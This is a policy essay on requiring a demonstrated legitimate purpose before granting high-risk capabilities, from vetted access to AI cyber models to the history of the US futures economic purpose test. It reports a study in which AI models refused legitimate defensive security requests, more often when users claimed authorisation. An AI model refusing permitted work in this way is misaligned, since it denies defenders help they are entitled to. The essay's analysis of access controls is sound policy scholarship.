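# Requiring a Demonstrated Legitimate Purpose Before Deploying High-Risk AI Capabilities

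## What a purpose test is and what it can be applied to

A purpose test is a rule that permits a product, a use or access only after the applicant shows a legitimate purpose for it. This reverses the default under an ordinary prohibition, where people may do whatever the law does not forbid. Governments have applied purpose tests to firearms, chemicals used in homemade bombs, and financial contracts.

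AI companies now apply something similar to their own models. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that by November 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were each giving approved security professionals capabilities that they withheld from other users. These capabilities are dual-use, meaning they can serve both protective and harmful ends. A model that can find the flaw in a bank's server can help the bank repair it or help a thief get in. This kind of arrangement, known as vetted access, only makes sense if a gatekeeper can tell the bank from the thief before granting access.

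### Purpose, safety and identity

In a purpose test, the gatekeeper examines the applicant's reason for wanting the capability. Gatekeepers often use it alongside two other checks that are easy to confuse with it. In a safety test, they decide whether the product is too dangerous to release. In an identity test, they check who the applicant is and whether anything on record counts against them.

British gun licensing contains all three. According to the government's *Guide on firearms licensing law*, an air pistol that can fire with more than 6 foot-pounds of energy is a prohibited weapon, and no certificate covers it, whoever applies. For weapons that a certificate can cover, the police must be satisfied that the applicant poses no threat to public safety and has "good reason" to own the gun. An applicant with a spotless record but no use for a rifle fails, as does a keen target shooter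 whom the police consider dangerous.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for controlling the computing power that AI training needs, describes "know your customer" rules, which come from banking, as verifying both a client's identity and their intent. A gatekeeper can check identity against records that existed before the application, such as a passport, a company registration or a criminal file. Intent is harder to verify because it concerns the future, and the best source of evidence about it is the applicant. A gatekeeper who has checked a passport has therefore learned almost nothing about purpose, though the paperwork may suggest that both have been verified.

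Purpose tests also differ from the approval of drugs and chemicals, where companies must produce scientific data on risk and the regulator's decision rests on experiments, even if people dispute the results. The legal scholar Saule Omarova drew on that model in *License to Deal* (2012), which proposed that banks should need a licence for each complex financial product they bring to market. Such experiments are mostly impossible in finance, so Omarova split the proposed licence into separate tests. The bank would have to show that the product has a genuine economic purpose, that the bank itself can manage the risks, and that the product would not endanger the financial system as a whole. The purpose test would be a judgement on "facts and circumstances", and Omarova wanted it to be demanding. The bank would have to name the intended users, identify a business need that existing products do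 not meet, and show that this need significantly outweighs the product's likely use for speculation or for getting round regulation. A vague statement that the product helps clients manage risk would not be enough.

A purpose test is useful only where good and bad uses are both reasonably common. If nearly every use is harmful, a flat ban is simpler. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) controls chemicals that can be turned into explosives. It lets member states license private buyers only up to a set concentration, because above that the risk outweighs the "negligible legitimate use" and weaker mixtures or substitutes achieve the same effect. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes a similar division for software. The company blocks ransomware development and mass data theft as almost always malicious, and its ordinary application process for security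 professionals does not lift that block. But exploiting a vulnerability has legitimate defensive uses, so an applicant's purpose is worth examining in that case.

### Products, people and uses

A purpose test can control the release of a product, a person's access to it, or a particular use of it. This choice determines how many decisions whoever applies the test has to make, and how much they know when they make them.

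US futures regulation is the main example of a purpose test on products. A futures contract is a standardised, exchange-traded agreement to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. From 1974 to 2000, an exchange that wanted to list a new contract had to show the regulator that people could reasonably be expected to use it for certain business purposes. The regulator made one decision per contract, and once a contract had passed, people with no such purpose could trade it too.

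A gun certificate controls a person's access. The gatekeeper makes one decision per applicant and has time to review documents, but afterwards must trust the holder in everything the holder may do. Controls on use apply to each act. For an AI model, this means software that sorts enormous numbers of requests as they arrive, usually with little to go on except the text.

Developers can combine controls on people with controls on uses. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on giving cyber defenders a head start, outlines a system in which most users get a model that automatically blocks requests for dual-use work, such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit (code showing that a flaw can be attacked). Trusted researchers can log in to make those requests, and the developer monitors how they use this access, partly to catch stolen credentials. Such a system needs a classifier that recognises the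 sensitive requests and a reliable way to decide whom to trust.

A purpose test applied only to the product would achieve little for a general-purpose AI model. Its maker could easily list many genuine, legitimate purposes, but the list would not show what the next user intends. The test is more useful when applied to a specialised model for attacking software, or to access or use.

### The steps of a gate

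A purpose test follows the same steps whatever it controls: a claim, evidence for the claim, a decision, a limited permission, monitoring, and withdrawal if things go wrong. The European Union's explosives regulation includes all six. Terrorists used home-made explosives in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016 and Manchester in 2017, according to the European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025), and the ingredients are easy to buy.

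Private individuals may not have the restricted chemicals unless their country runs a licensing scheme. Where it does, the applicant claims a use, and the authority weighs the evidence on whether there is a "demonstrable need", whether the use is legitimate, whether a weaker or different substance would serve, how the applicant will store the chemical, and whether the applicant has criminal convictions anywhere in the EU. If the authority has reasonable grounds to doubt the purpose, it must refuse, and the applicant can appeal. A licence lists the substances it covers and lasts at most three years, and the seller records the amount of each purchase on it. While the licence is valid, the authority can require the holder to show that the original conditions still hold, and can suspend or revoke the licence if they do not.

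Sellers must report a transaction within 24 hours if they consider it suspicious. The regulation lists warning signs: a customer who cannot plausibly explain the intended use, wants unusual quantities or combinations, or insists on paying large amounts in cash.

Business customers need no licence. The seller asks for proof of identity, the customer's trade and the intended use, and then judges whether the use fits the trade. For example, buying a fertiliser ingredient fits a farm but not a hairdresser. This check is quick and inexpensive, but the seller making it loses a sale by refusing. The seller's duty is also weaker, since a seller with doubts "may" refuse, while a licensing authority must. The seller must still report the attempted purchase.

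The main difficulty is verifying what applicants claim. An applicant can lie in an attestation, a signed statement that something is true, without consequence unless somebody checks it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) separates the claim from the check for customers who buy large amounts of computing power. The customer first declares a line of business and the intended workloads, and the provider then compares the declaration with official records. This catches careless lies but not a customer who has set up a shell company with matching records, so the paper treats the check as one layer of enforcement, not the main defence against determined adversaries.

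Applicants also look for the weakest checks. The European Commission's proposal for the explosives regulation, available on IPEX, cites reports of criminals who sought the chemicals in member states with looser rules, or online, where sellers did not always apply the rules. Under the law then in force, companies could also buy chemicals for which they had no professional need. The 2019 regulation addresses this by making need part of the definition of a professional user.

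For AI models, the developer currently makes the decision. Vaibhav Garg and three colleagues at the cable company Comcast object to this in a paper for Aspen Digital. They want public answers to five questions: who is eligible, what participants must do in return, in what order access widens, who coordinates the process, and who sets the rules and penalties. Comcast is not a neutral party, since it runs the kind of infrastructure that would qualify under the paper's criteria. The complaint is still fair, because a company refused without explanation cannot tell whether the reason was risk, relevance or a lack of connections.

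Monitoring is useful even when the access check before it screens users poorly. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which proposes stricter access rules for more capable systems, makes this argument for registration and identity checks, which provide someone identifiable to hold accountable, a record of use, and a way to intervene.

### Hedging and speculation

The US test for futures depended on the difference between hedging and speculation. Hedging means taking a position to offset a risk that a business already bears, while speculation means seeking to profit from a price or event without a prior risk to offset.

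*The Economic Purpose of Futures Contracts*, from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures, explains hedging with the example of a Kansas wheat farmer. The farmer plants in spring and expects 50,000 bushels. Futures for December delivery trade at $3.50 a bushel, which would give the farmer a reasonable profit. Each contract covers 5,000 bushels, so the farmer sells ten. By harvest the price has dropped to $3.00. The farmer sells the wheat locally for $150,000, which is $25,000 less than it would have brought at $3.50, but gains $25,000 by buying back the contracts for 50 cents a bushel less than they sold for. Leaving aside fees and local price differences, the total is $175,000, or $3.50 a bushel. If the price had risen to $4.00 instead, the wheat would have brought in $25,000 more than at $3.50 and the futures would have lost $25,000, so the total would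 have been the same.

A miller who must buy 50,000 bushels at harvest worries instead that the price will rise, and so buys ten contracts in spring. When the price falls, the miller loses $25,000 on the futures and pays $25,000 less for the grain. Both businesses have fixed their price months ahead.

Now suppose that someone with no wheat and no mill also sells ten contracts at $3.50. This person makes $25,000 if the price falls to $3.00 and loses as much if it rises to $4.00. The order is identical to the farmer's, but the farmer's is a hedge and this one is a bet, because the farmer has 50,000 bushels growing in Kansas, which the exchange cannot see. Other cases are harder to classify. Omarova points out that a trader may be hedging a position that was itself speculative, and that a long chain of hedges can add up to a very large bet.

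Businesses also use futures for price basing, which means setting prices in ordinary commercial deals by reference to a futures price. The regulator evaluated whether traders could be expected to use a contract for either hedging or price basing "on more than an occasional basis", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026).

### The same request from a defender and an attacker

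AI models that work on software raise the same problem as wheat. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". This may come from a programmer who wants to patch a product or an intruder looking for a way in, and the answer is equally useful to both. According to Shao, OpenAI says that researchers using its GPT-6 Cyber model produced working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and that 588 of these vulnerabilities were previously unknown. The people who maintain Linux can use these findings to fix the flaws.

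Developers can respond by blocking the whole subject for ordinary users. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its general models "block most cyber work". This hinders defenders too, and *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often. It used 2,390 requests from a US student competition in which teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request had a legitimate purpose. Three models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, counting evasive and uselessly generic answers as refusals. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means closing off ways in.

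Stating a purpose made refusal more likely. The refusal rate was 21.8% when students mentioned that they were on the defending team or had authorisation, and 11.6% when they did not. The tasks do not seem to explain the difference, because the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7% when the researchers reworded the same requests without the claim.

The models date from 2024, so the percentages are probably a poor guide to current systems, but the underlying difficulty remains. Campbell and colleagues interpret the results as a failure to take authorisation into account, and suggest that the models may have learned to associate claims of authorisation with attackers, who also make them. But a model with access only to the conversation cannot check such a claim, and it would be wrong to simply believe it. If purpose is to count, the evidence for it has to come from outside the conversation,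 which is the argument for examining people before they get access.

### What the errors cost

A purpose test can falsely approve an applicant who will misuse the capability or falsely refuse one who would not. The following example and its numbers are invented.

If 100 of 10,000 applicants are malicious, and a purpose test rejects 80% of them along with 10% of the honest applicants, then 20 malicious and 8,910 honest applicants are admitted, and 990 honest applicants are rejected. The malicious share falls from 1% of applicants to about 0.22% of those admitted.

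Applicants then learn which answers succeed. Malicious applicants name a plausible employer and describe a plausible project, so the test now stops only 30% of them, while nothing changes for honest applicants.

| | Before applicants learn what to say | After |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious applicants stopped | 80 | 30 |
| Malicious applicants admitted | 20 | 70 |
| Honest applicants refused | 990 | 990 |
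| Malicious share of those admitted | 0.22% | 0.78% |
| Honest refusals per malicious applicant stopped | about 12 | 33 |

The gate lowers the malicious share only if it refuses malicious applicants at a higher rate than honest ones. If coaching went further and the gate stopped only 10% of malicious applicants, the same rate at which it refuses honest ones, 90 of the 9,000 people admitted would be malicious and the share would be back at exactly 1%. The gate would then do no better than refusing 10% of applicants at random, and it would still refuse 990 honest people.

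Repeat applications have a similar effect. Suppose the original gate, which stops 80% of malicious applicants, lets refused applicants try again under a new name, and each attempt is independent of the last. Of the 100 malicious applicants, 20 get in on the first try, 36 by the second, and about 49 by the third. Real gatekeepers keep records partly for this reason.

The invented 10% is plausible given the 12.2% that Campbell and colleagues found, although they counted refused requests, not refused people. The gate is worthwhile at first if one malicious user can do more harm than 12 false refusals. Once applicants have learned what to say, that user's harm has to exceed that of 33. Both figures assume that a malicious applicant who is refused goes without the capability. Some can get it elsewhere, for instance from an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run), and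 the table counts them as stopped even though they still do the harm.

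## How US regulators adopted and applied the economic purpose test for futures

Farmers' anger at speculators nearly ended futures trading in the United States. In 1892 and 1893 both houses of Congress passed bills to tax grain and cotton futures out of existence, and the legislation failed only because supporters fell just short of a two-thirds vote on a late procedural motion. This history appears in the U.S. Senate's *Commodity Futures Trading Commission Act of 1974* (1974), which contains the committee and conference reports on the bill that created the CFTC. Much of the farmers' complaint was about manipulation. A trader who "corners" a market buys so much of the available supply that everyone else must pay whatever the trader asks, and farm prices fell further when corners collapsed.

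Congress eventually chose regulation. Under the Grain Futures Act of 1922 and the Commodity Exchange Act of 1936, an exchange needed federal designation as a "contract market" before it could trade futures in certain farm products. To qualify, the exchange had to keep records, guard against manipulation and false market reports, and open its books to inspectors. Omarova notes that the law did not specify whether a contract needed a commercial use. The government also did not have to approve a contract's terms in advance. From 1968, the Secretary of Agriculture could disapprove a trading rule that violated the statute, but could do no more.

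The regulator's main sanction was to suspend or revoke an exchange's designation, which would shut the market for everyone who relied on it. In the law review article *The Commodity Futures Trading Commission Act of 1974*, the Washington lawyers Purcell and Valdez (1976) write that the agency was so reluctant to do this that it became passive. Futures in coffee, sugar, lumber, silver and foreign currencies had no federal oversight.

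The arrangement came under strain in the early 1970s. The government had once held large stocks of the major crops and released them when prices rose. Without those stocks, merchants and processors hedged more, and wide price swings attracted speculators. By 1973 futures trading exceeded $500 billion a year, more than twice the value of all US securities trading, according to the US Senate committee. That year the *Des Moines Register* ran six articles on lax regulation.

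Lawmakers did not want to drive speculators out, though. Hedgers need speculators to trade with, because at any moment more farmers may want to sell futures than millers want to buy them. The Senate committee opened its report with a 1905 passage in which Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes called speculation by competent people "the self-adjustment of society to the probable". Since nearly any successful contract would attract speculators, regulators applying a purpose test could only usefully ask whether the contract would also attract commercial users.

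### The test in Congress

The House bill, H.R. 13113, put the burden of proof on the exchange. The exchange had to show only a reasonable expectation, either that producers, merchants or consumers would use the contract for price basing or that businesses handling the commodity would use it to hedge.

The test was fairly generous. Either kind of use was enough, and the bill set no minimum share of trading for commercial users, so a contract could pass even if speculators did nine-tenths of the trading. The bill was stricter about who counted as a hedger, requiring a business that handled the commodity or its products. An investor offsetting one investment with another did not qualify.

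The exchanges objected that nobody can predict the uses of a new product. Purcell and Valdez report that the exchanges feared the regulator would block innovative contracts before they could build a track record. Any purpose test on a new product has this problem, because the best evidence of how people use something comes from letting them use it. But the House bill required only a reasonable expectation, and an exchange can gather evidence for one before it launches a contract. It can count the businesses exposed to a price, measure how much the price moves, and ask those businesses whether they would trade.

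Some free-market critics made the more radical argument that a contract serves an economic purpose if and only if it sells. If they were right, the test would be redundant, because trading after listing would show whether a contract had a purpose. But their argument makes any popular bet useful by definition, and whether such bets are useful is the point in dispute.

The Senate replaced the House test with a requirement that an exchange demonstrate that trading in the contract "will not be contrary to the public interest". Omarova attributes the change to industry pressure. The conference committee that reconciled the two bills kept the Senate's wording but explained in its report that this broader language would include "the concept of the 'economic purpose' test" from the House bill, subject to the final test of the public interest. The House adopted the conference report by 375 votes to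 4, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 93rd Congress > House > Vote 975*, and President Ford signed the bill in October 1974.

The compromise left the economic purpose test in a committee's explanation rather than in the statute. The CFTC, which took over regulation in April 1975, required every new contract to pass both an economic purpose test and a broader public interest test. Because the statute did not specify what an exchange had to prove about purpose, the agency could decide how much proof to require and later require less without going back to Congress.

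### What an exchange had to file

The CFTC published its requirements in 1975 as Guideline No. 1. An exchange had to show that it reasonably expected commercial users to use a futures contract for hedging or price basing more than occasionally. A single hedge by one bakery would not meet this standard, but the guideline did not specify a minimum trading volume or number of businesses.

The exchange also had to describe the cash market, where the commodity itself is bought and sold. The statute required delivery at a place with an active cash market and official inspection. Sellers of futures could then buy what they needed to deliver, and buyers who took delivery could resell the commodity.

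Finally, the exchange had to justify the contract's terms, such as delivery locations and the price adjustments for better or worse grades. It had to explain any departure from normal trade practice, generally with economic data, because expert opinion alone was not enough. The CFTC also examined whether the exchange could police trading in the new contract, and it could refuse designation if the exchange could not.

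The CFTC's *Appendix A to Part 5*, the 1999 text of the guideline, describes an application in the most detail. By then the agency had reduced much of the application to a form. For a contract with physical delivery, the form lists 15 terms, from the grade of the commodity to the smallest permitted price change. The exchange enters its proposal for each term and explains how it matches cash market practice or why it differs. If the CFTC has already approved an identical term for an active contract in the same commodity, the exchange can cite that rule instead of explaining its proposal.

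The exchange must also estimate how much of the commodity would be available for delivery in the months when supplies are lowest. The limit on how much a speculator may hold as delivery approaches can be at most a quarter of this estimate. If the estimate for a new wheat contract is 20 million bushels, the limit can be at most 5 million bushels, or 1,000 contracts of 5,000 bushels each. Without a limit, a speculator could buy futures for more wheat than the sellers could deliver, and then charge them a high price to release them from their contracts.

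Some contracts end in a cash payment based on a published price, with no delivery. A manipulator would target that price, so the exchange had to explain on the form how it was calculated and who could influence it. An exchange that compiled the price from its own survey needed answers from at least four firms that did not trade the commodity, or eight that traded it for their own account.

Almost everything on the form concerns manipulation. A good answer shows that merchants could use the contract and that a speculator would have trouble distorting its price, but it is much weaker evidence that merchants would use the contract.

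Applications also took time to review. The CFTC normally published a notice and invited public comment, and it had to give the Treasury and the Federal Reserve at least 45 days to comment on futures in government debt. From 1983, it generally had up to a year to decide.

### How the showing of purpose shrank

The guideline changed three times, according to the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a proposed rule on event contracts that reviews the old test. The 1982 revision adapted it to products that had hardly existed when Congress wrote the law, including futures on financial instruments and indexes, and contracts settled in cash. The House bill had referred to businesses "engaged in handling" a commodity, which describes a grain merchant better than someone exposed to a stock index.

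After the 1992 revision, exchanges no longer had to show separately that people would use a contract for hedging or price basing. The CFTC reasoned that a contract's purpose was "often implicit, or encapsulated," in the exchange's demonstration that its terms met the guideline.

This argument is sensible for a traditional farm contract. If a wheat contract specifies the grade that millers buy and a place where they buy it, a miller can hedge with it, and a separate explanation of its use in hedging adds little. But the argument establishes only that the contract is usable. It also works less well for an index, which nobody buys or sells in a cash market, so there is less trade practice for the terms to match. The agency dropped the separate showing for all contracts, including those whose terms gave the least evidence of purpose.

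Under the guideline as further streamlined in 1999, an exchange had to provide evidence of hedging or price basing only "as specifically requested" by the CFTC. The equivalent clause for options does not mention hedging or price basing. By then, an exchange could file a complete application without separately explaining who would use the contract. Omarova describes the affirmative showing as an obligation that applied to every contract from 1974 to 2000, which fits the early years but not the end of that period.

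The 1999 text allowed the CFTC to ask whether businesses had used a contract, "initially or on a continuing basis". The agency could have answered the exchanges' original objection by approving a new contract on a reasonable forecast and then checking that forecast against a few years of trading. But the guideline made this review optional and set no date for it.

### What the CFTC approved

On 18 July 1975 the CFTC authorised exchanges to continue trading contracts in commodities that had not previously been federally regulated, according to its history of the 1970s. These included the foreign currency futures that the Chicago Mercantile Exchange had introduced in 1972. Exchanges then applied to trade new contracts, and the range of approved contracts soon extended far beyond farm products.

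The table lists examples from the CFTC's 2026 review. The last column illustrates who might hedge with each contract and does not come from the applications.

| Year approved | Subject of the contract | A business that might hedge with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Mortgage-backed certificates | A mortgage lender |
| 1981 | Interest on dollar deposits held abroad | A company with a floating-rate loan |
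| 1982 | Value Line stock index | A fund that owns shares |
| 1985 | Consumer price index | An employer whose wages rise with inflation |
| 1987 | Long-term corporate bond index | An insurer that owns bonds |
| 1992 | Catastrophe insurance | An insurer in a hurricane zone |
| 1992 | Barge freight rates | A grain shipper |
| 1995 | North Dakota spring wheat yields | A wheat farmer |
| 1999 | Atlanta temperatures | A gas or electricity supplier |

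The last column was easy to fill in, which suggests a weakness in the test. Almost any number that moves unpredictably costs somebody money when it moves the wrong way, so the test excludes very little if a plausible hedger is enough to pass it.

Many employers and pension funds could honestly have given hedging as their purpose for trading the 1985 consumer price index futures contract. For example, an employer might have a $50 million wage bill that rises with the index. If inflation is two percentage points higher than the employer planned for, wages cost an extra $1 million. Futures that gain value as the index rises could cover that loss.

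These businesses might still not trade the contract. Each buyer needs a seller, and the natural seller is a business that suffers when inflation is low. If few such businesses exist or want to trade, speculators must take the other side, and they may want a high price for it. An exchange can be right about a contract's purpose and still find that hardly anyone uses it. The CFTC's 2026 review cites the contract's approval as evidence of how permissive the test was, but gives no trading volume. Approval shows that the agency accepted a purpose for the contract, but only trading records could show how many businesses used it and how their number compared with that of speculators.

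The CFTC evidently expected some approved contracts to fail, since the 1999 form lets exchanges borrow terms only from contracts that are not "dormant". In futures, approving a contract that nobody trades harms almost no one. Approving one that speculators trade heavily and businesses ignore would have been a more serious failure of the test. A list of approvals cannot show whether either happened.

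Traders also abused contracts that had a good commercial purpose. In May 1976 the New York Mercantile Exchange declared a default in its Maine potato contract, and the CFTC later brought manipulation charges against traders on both sides. In 1977 the agency went to court over soybean holdings above the legal limit of three million bushels, seeking to make seven of the Hunts, a Dallas family, and a company linked to them cut their positions. In 1979 it halted trading in a Chicago wheat contract to prevent manipulation. These contracts would have passed any reasonable purpose test, because potatoes, soybeans and wheat all have obvious commercial users. The CFTC had to use position limits, emergency powers and prosecution against the traders.

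### What zero prohibitions mean

In its 2026 review, the CFTC concludes that the test was controversial, hard to apply and "of limited relevance". Its main evidence is that no standard for finding a lack of economic purpose "has ever been applied to prohibit any futures contract". The agency had an interest in this conclusion because it was proposing new rules for event contracts and arguing that Congress had not meant to revive the old test for them. A record of 25 years without a prohibition supports that argument.

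The statement also does not cover applications that exchanges withdrew, contracts they changed before approval, or ideas they never submitted, so the absence of prohibitions does not show whether the test worked. Suppose exchanges think of 100 contracts, 20 of which have no commercial use. If they drop those 20 because they expect a refusal, the CFTC receives 80 applications and approves them all. If they submit all 100 and the CFTC approves every one, there are still no prohibitions, even though the test has screened out none of the 20.

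Early evidence suggests that the CFTC did not apply the test strictly. In 1976, about a year after Guideline No. 1 appeared, a CFTC advisory committee endorsed what it called the Commission's "demonstrated approach", which was to deny designation only on a finding that trading would be against the public interest. This approach, as the committee described it, reversed the burden of proof, because the statute required the exchange to show that a contract was not contrary to the public interest.

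The committee thought this was the right policy. It argued that futures prices guide decisions about what to produce, store and consume, so any actively traded contract will probably benefit the economy unless it has a flaw. It added that a contract that fails goes untraded, while requiring proof of purpose would hamper innovation. The argument is strong for a commodity such as wheat, where farmers and millers act on the price. But it assumes that somebody outside the market has a use for the price, which is part of what the economic purpose test was supposed to establish.

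The other reading is that the test discouraged exchanges from proposing contracts that would fail it. In a 1989 treatise that Omarova quotes, the lawyers Philip McBride Johnson and Thomas Lee Hazen wrote that a contract without a commercial purpose faced "long odds of ever being approved". Applying was also a burden. At a congressional hearing in 1982, Alvin Donahoo of the Minneapolis Grain Exchange called the approval process "very costly and time consuming". An exchange facing that expense and delay will think harder before proposing a weak contract, even if the regulator never rejects one. But the same burden discourages good proposals too, especially at small exchanges, so Donahoo's complaint does not show that the process specifically deterred contracts without a purpose.

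Regulators and exchanges could also settle disagreements informally. Omarova points out that a few powerful exchanges dominated the industry and regulated their own members. They cooperated with the CFTC more than they opposed it, and private persuasion suited both sides better than public refusals. This closeness could also have made the agency too accommodating, and Omarova says it is hard to tell how rigorously the CFTC applied its mandate.

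Apart from the economic purpose test, the 1974 law let the CFTC order changes to a contract's delivery terms to prevent manipulation, congestion or abnormal movements of the commodity. The agency had not formally used this power by 1989, but Johnson and Hazen's treatise compares it to a "gunboat in the harbor" whose presence persuaded exchanges to rethink some of their contracts. This is good evidence that the CFTC influenced contract terms in private, but it does not show that anyone abandoned a contract because it lacked an economic purpose.

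### The corn and soybean dispute

The clearest case of the CFTC putting pressure on an exchange involved the Chicago Board of Trade's long-standing corn and soybean futures, whose purpose was not in serious doubt. In December 1996 the CFTC notified the exchange that the contracts' delivery terms were no longer adequate to prevent manipulation, market congestion or abnormal movements of the crops.

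Delivery terms determine how closely a futures price follows the price of the actual crop. If a contract allows delivery only at places where little grain now passes, a trader can more easily gain control of the deliverable supply, and farmers elsewhere can't hedge as well. The U.S. Senate committee anticipated such disputes in 1974 and wanted the CFTC to investigate farmers' complaints about delivery points and give them a full hearing.

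The law gave an exchange 75 days after a notice to correct its terms, and then a chance to be heard before the CFTC could impose changes itself. The dispute took about 17 months. The Board of Trade changed the terms, and the CFTC approved its application on 7 May 1998.

Omarova uses the episode to warn against exaggerating how cosy the relationship was, and it does show that the CFTC was willing to confront a powerful exchange. The CFTC objected to specific terms, which it could compare with how the grain trade worked, and it could say what had to change. It had no comparable way to challenge an exchange's forecast that businesses would hedge with a new contract. Together with the advisory committee's account and the 1992 revision, this makes it likely that reviewing the terms had more effect than asking about purpose.

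### Evidence that would settle the question

The CFTC's application files would be the most direct evidence of the test's effect, because they should show how many applications exchanges withdrew or rewrote and what the staff had asked beforehand. If exchanges repeatedly withdrew applications after the staff asked who would hedge with a contract, the test filtered out weak proposals without the CFTC formally refusing them. If the staff's letters dealt almost entirely with delivery points and position limits, the purpose requirement added little.

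Those files would not include ideas that exchanges dropped on their own. Minutes of the exchanges' new-product committees could fill the gap if they recorded why a proposal failed. A rejection counts as deterrence by the test only if the exchange expected the CFTC to object, and an exchange might instead have rejected a contract because it expected no customers.

Trading records could show whether the forecasts were right. Purcell and Valdez expected the CFTC's definition of hedging to serve as the basis for statistics on hedging in each market, which would help people judge the contracts' economic usefulness. Heavy trading in approved contracts with almost no hedgers would be strong evidence against the test, while the presence of many hedgers would be harder to interpret. Exchanges had a commercial reason to seek hedgers anyway, because they assumed, as regulators did, that a contract without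 commercial users was unlikely to last.

The hedging figures would also need careful interpretation. Purcell and Valdez describe "selective" hedgers, who protect all of their stock when they expect prices to fall and none when they expect them to rise. A business that does this is partly betting on the price, even though it owns the grain.

The 1992 revision offers the best natural comparison for testing whether the separate showing of purpose made a difference. Exchanges no longer had to justify a contract's purpose separately, but they still needed the CFTC's approval. If the showing had held back purely speculative contracts, more of them should have appeared over the next few years, with fewer commercial users in each. If nothing changed, the showing had probably been a formality. Financial markets were changing quickly in the 1990s for other reasons, so the comparison would have to be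 between new contracts and older ones in similar markets. The years after Congress repealed the requirement in 2000 are less useful because prior approval was no longer mandatory either.

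## Why the economic purpose test was dropped in 2000

Congress ended the economic purpose test in December 2000 by abolishing the approval process that contained it. Some exchanges had asked for roughly the same change in 1982. For most of the years in between, the CFTC kept the approval process and made it faster.

### From a year to ten days

The main argument against the test was still the one the CFTC's advisory committee had made in 1976. If active trading is a sign that a contract is beneficial, and traders ignore contracts they don't want, then approving a bad contract does little harm, while refusing a good one forgoes its benefits. On this argument, a regulator should check contracts for flaws and let traders decide which are useful.

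Exchanges made much the same case to Congress in 1982, when the CFTC's authorisation was due for renewal, but Congress kept the test. The CFTC's 2026 review quotes Lee Berendt of Comex, a New York metals exchange, who testified that approval "could be left to free market forces". Clayton Yeutter of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange wanted the market to judge whether a lawful contract was useful.

By the mid-1990s the CFTC was deciding on new contracts in far less than the year the law generally allowed. Its *Revised Procedures for Commission Review and Approval of Applications* (1996) reports that reviews took about three months on average and that the agency approved about 230 new contracts in four years, including contracts on electricity, air pollution allowances and shrimp.

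The same document contains a good defence of prior approval. CFTC staff interviewed people in the trade, and the public could comment. The agency wrote that this review "not infrequently" exposed defects, many of them serious, which exchanges corrected before anyone traded. Correcting them once trading had begun might take emergency action, after hedgers had lost money. But the CFTC was worried about manipulation, cornering and distorted prices, and it did not claim that its reviewers had caught a contract without commercial users.

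The 1996 document proposed a "fast track", which began in April 1997. An exchange no longer had to wait for a decision, because a contract counted as approved if the CFTC did not object within a time limit. The limit was 10 days for certain cash-settled contracts and 45 days for most others, including contracts with physical delivery, whose terms needed more checking. The proposal required applications to be complete when filed and allowed the CFTC another 30 days for those that raised new or complex issues.

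The CFTC's *Economic and Public Interest Requirements for Contract Market Designation* (1999) reports that the agency approved 59 contracts by the fast track in its first two years or so, 26 of them by the 10-day route, and another 55 by ordinary review. That is a little over 50 contracts a year, about the same pace as before 1997. Waiting for approval had probably not been holding back many contracts, although it may have mattered to an exchange racing a rival to list one.

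### The petition of June 1999

The exchanges wanted to end the approval requirement altogether. In the late 1990s the CFTC began letting foreign exchanges, including Germany's Eurex, place trading terminals in the United States without going through its designation process. On 25 June 1999 the three largest US futures exchanges, the New York Mercantile Exchange and its two Chicago rivals, petitioned for similar freedom. They asked to list contracts without approval, change their rules on ten days' notice, and adopt trading procedures comparable to those of a foreign competitor. In a joint letter published by the market news service Mondo Visione, they said they needed this relief "to compete on equal terms".

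The CFTC responded in July with a two-year pilot programme. An exchange could list a new contract immediately, provided it applied for approval within 45 days. This partly answered the exchanges' 1974 objection that nobody can predict how people will use a new product, because the CFTC would have seen some trading before it decided.

The exchanges called the proposal a "key first step", according to Mondo Visione's *CBOT, CME and NYMEX Respond to CFTC Proposal* (1999), but they opposed its central feature. Their comments appear in the CFTC's *Revised Procedures for Listing New Contracts* (1999). The Chicago Mercantile Exchange argued that traders would avoid a contract that the CFTC might later reject or change. The Chicago Board of Trade said this had already happened with its soybean oil futures, where some users said the label "pending Commission approval" had discouraged trades between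 delivery months.

That concern was reasonable, since a trader cannot easily value a contract whose delivery terms may change while the position is open. But the exchanges were now objecting to approval both before trading, because of the delay, and after it began, because of the uncertainty. If both objections were decisive, the CFTC could not approve a contract at any point.

The CFTC gave way in its final rule, announced in November 1999 and effective from January 2000. An exchange could now list a contract indefinitely by certifying that the contract complied with the law. The agency said it was confident that the exchanges were ready for more responsibility. It kept its powers to strike down or alter an exchange's rules and to intervene in emergencies. If an exchange certified a contract wrongly, the CFTC could act against the exchange, but trades already made would remain valid.

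For exchanges that chose this route, the purpose test stopped applying nearly a year before Congress acted. A CFTC staff report in January 2000, *A New Regulatory Framework*, then recommended permanently ending mandatory approval and replacing detailed rules with broad principles. Congress adopted most of the agency's proposals in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, passed on 15 December 2000. The House Committee on Agriculture's report on an earlier version of the bill, *Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* (2000), describes the aim as turning the CFTC from a "frontline" regulator into an oversight agency.

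### What replaced the test

The 2000 Act repealed the legal basis for the purpose test, which was the requirement that an exchange show that a contract was not contrary to the public interest. Exchanges instead had to comply with a list of "core principles". The most important for new products was that an exchange may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". Exchanges also had to monitor trading and limit speculators' positions where needed.

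An exchange shows that it complies by self-certification, which means it states in writing that a product meets the law's requirements and then lists it. It can file a contract's terms and certification on Monday and open trading on Tuesday. It can still choose to ask the CFTC for approval and, if the CFTC grants it, may advertise the contract as approved.

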